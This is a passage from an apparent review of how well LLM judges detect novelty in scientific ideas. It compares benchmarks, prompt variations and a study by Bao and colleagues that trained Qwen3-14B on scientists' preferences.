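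Definitions of novelty also differ. Suppose a proposal applies a known method for reading medical scans to satellite photographs. It is "novel" by the Idea Novelty Checker's definition, could get 0.7 out of 1 from the prompt in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, and would probably get 3 out of 5 under RINoBench's rubric. A judge that applies one definition correctly will disagree with experts who use another. This may have happened in RINoBench, because the ICLR reviewers never saw its rubric. They had rated "novelty and significance" together, after reading the whole paper.

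The Idea Novelty Checker study has the most direct evidence on how instructions affect novelty judgments, since it changed only the instructions and kept the model, the ideas and the ten papers the same. GPT-4o's accuracy was 68% with a plain prompt and 81% with examples that experts had labelled and explained, a difference of about four ideas out of only 32. In RQ-Bench, sharing a written rubric wasn't enough to make experts and judges agree, so examples may convey what a rubric leaves out.

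A much larger study, by Bao and colleagues, also suggests that judges can learn what experts mean. It compared automatic scores with 25,139 sets of ratings by scientists. But none of the three LLM judges they prompted correlated above 0.35 with the scientists on any criterion. The judges rated nearly everything as fairly good, and they scored language models' hypotheses as more novel than human authors' hypotheses. On 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, distance measures and other standard novelty scores picked the one that scientists considered more novel about as often as guessing would. Judges that compared the two directly did slightly better, at 53% to 61% across the rating criteria, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

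Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. In biology, it picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time. The model learned which hypotheses scientists find novel, so it would probably miss whatever they miss, including any disguised copies.
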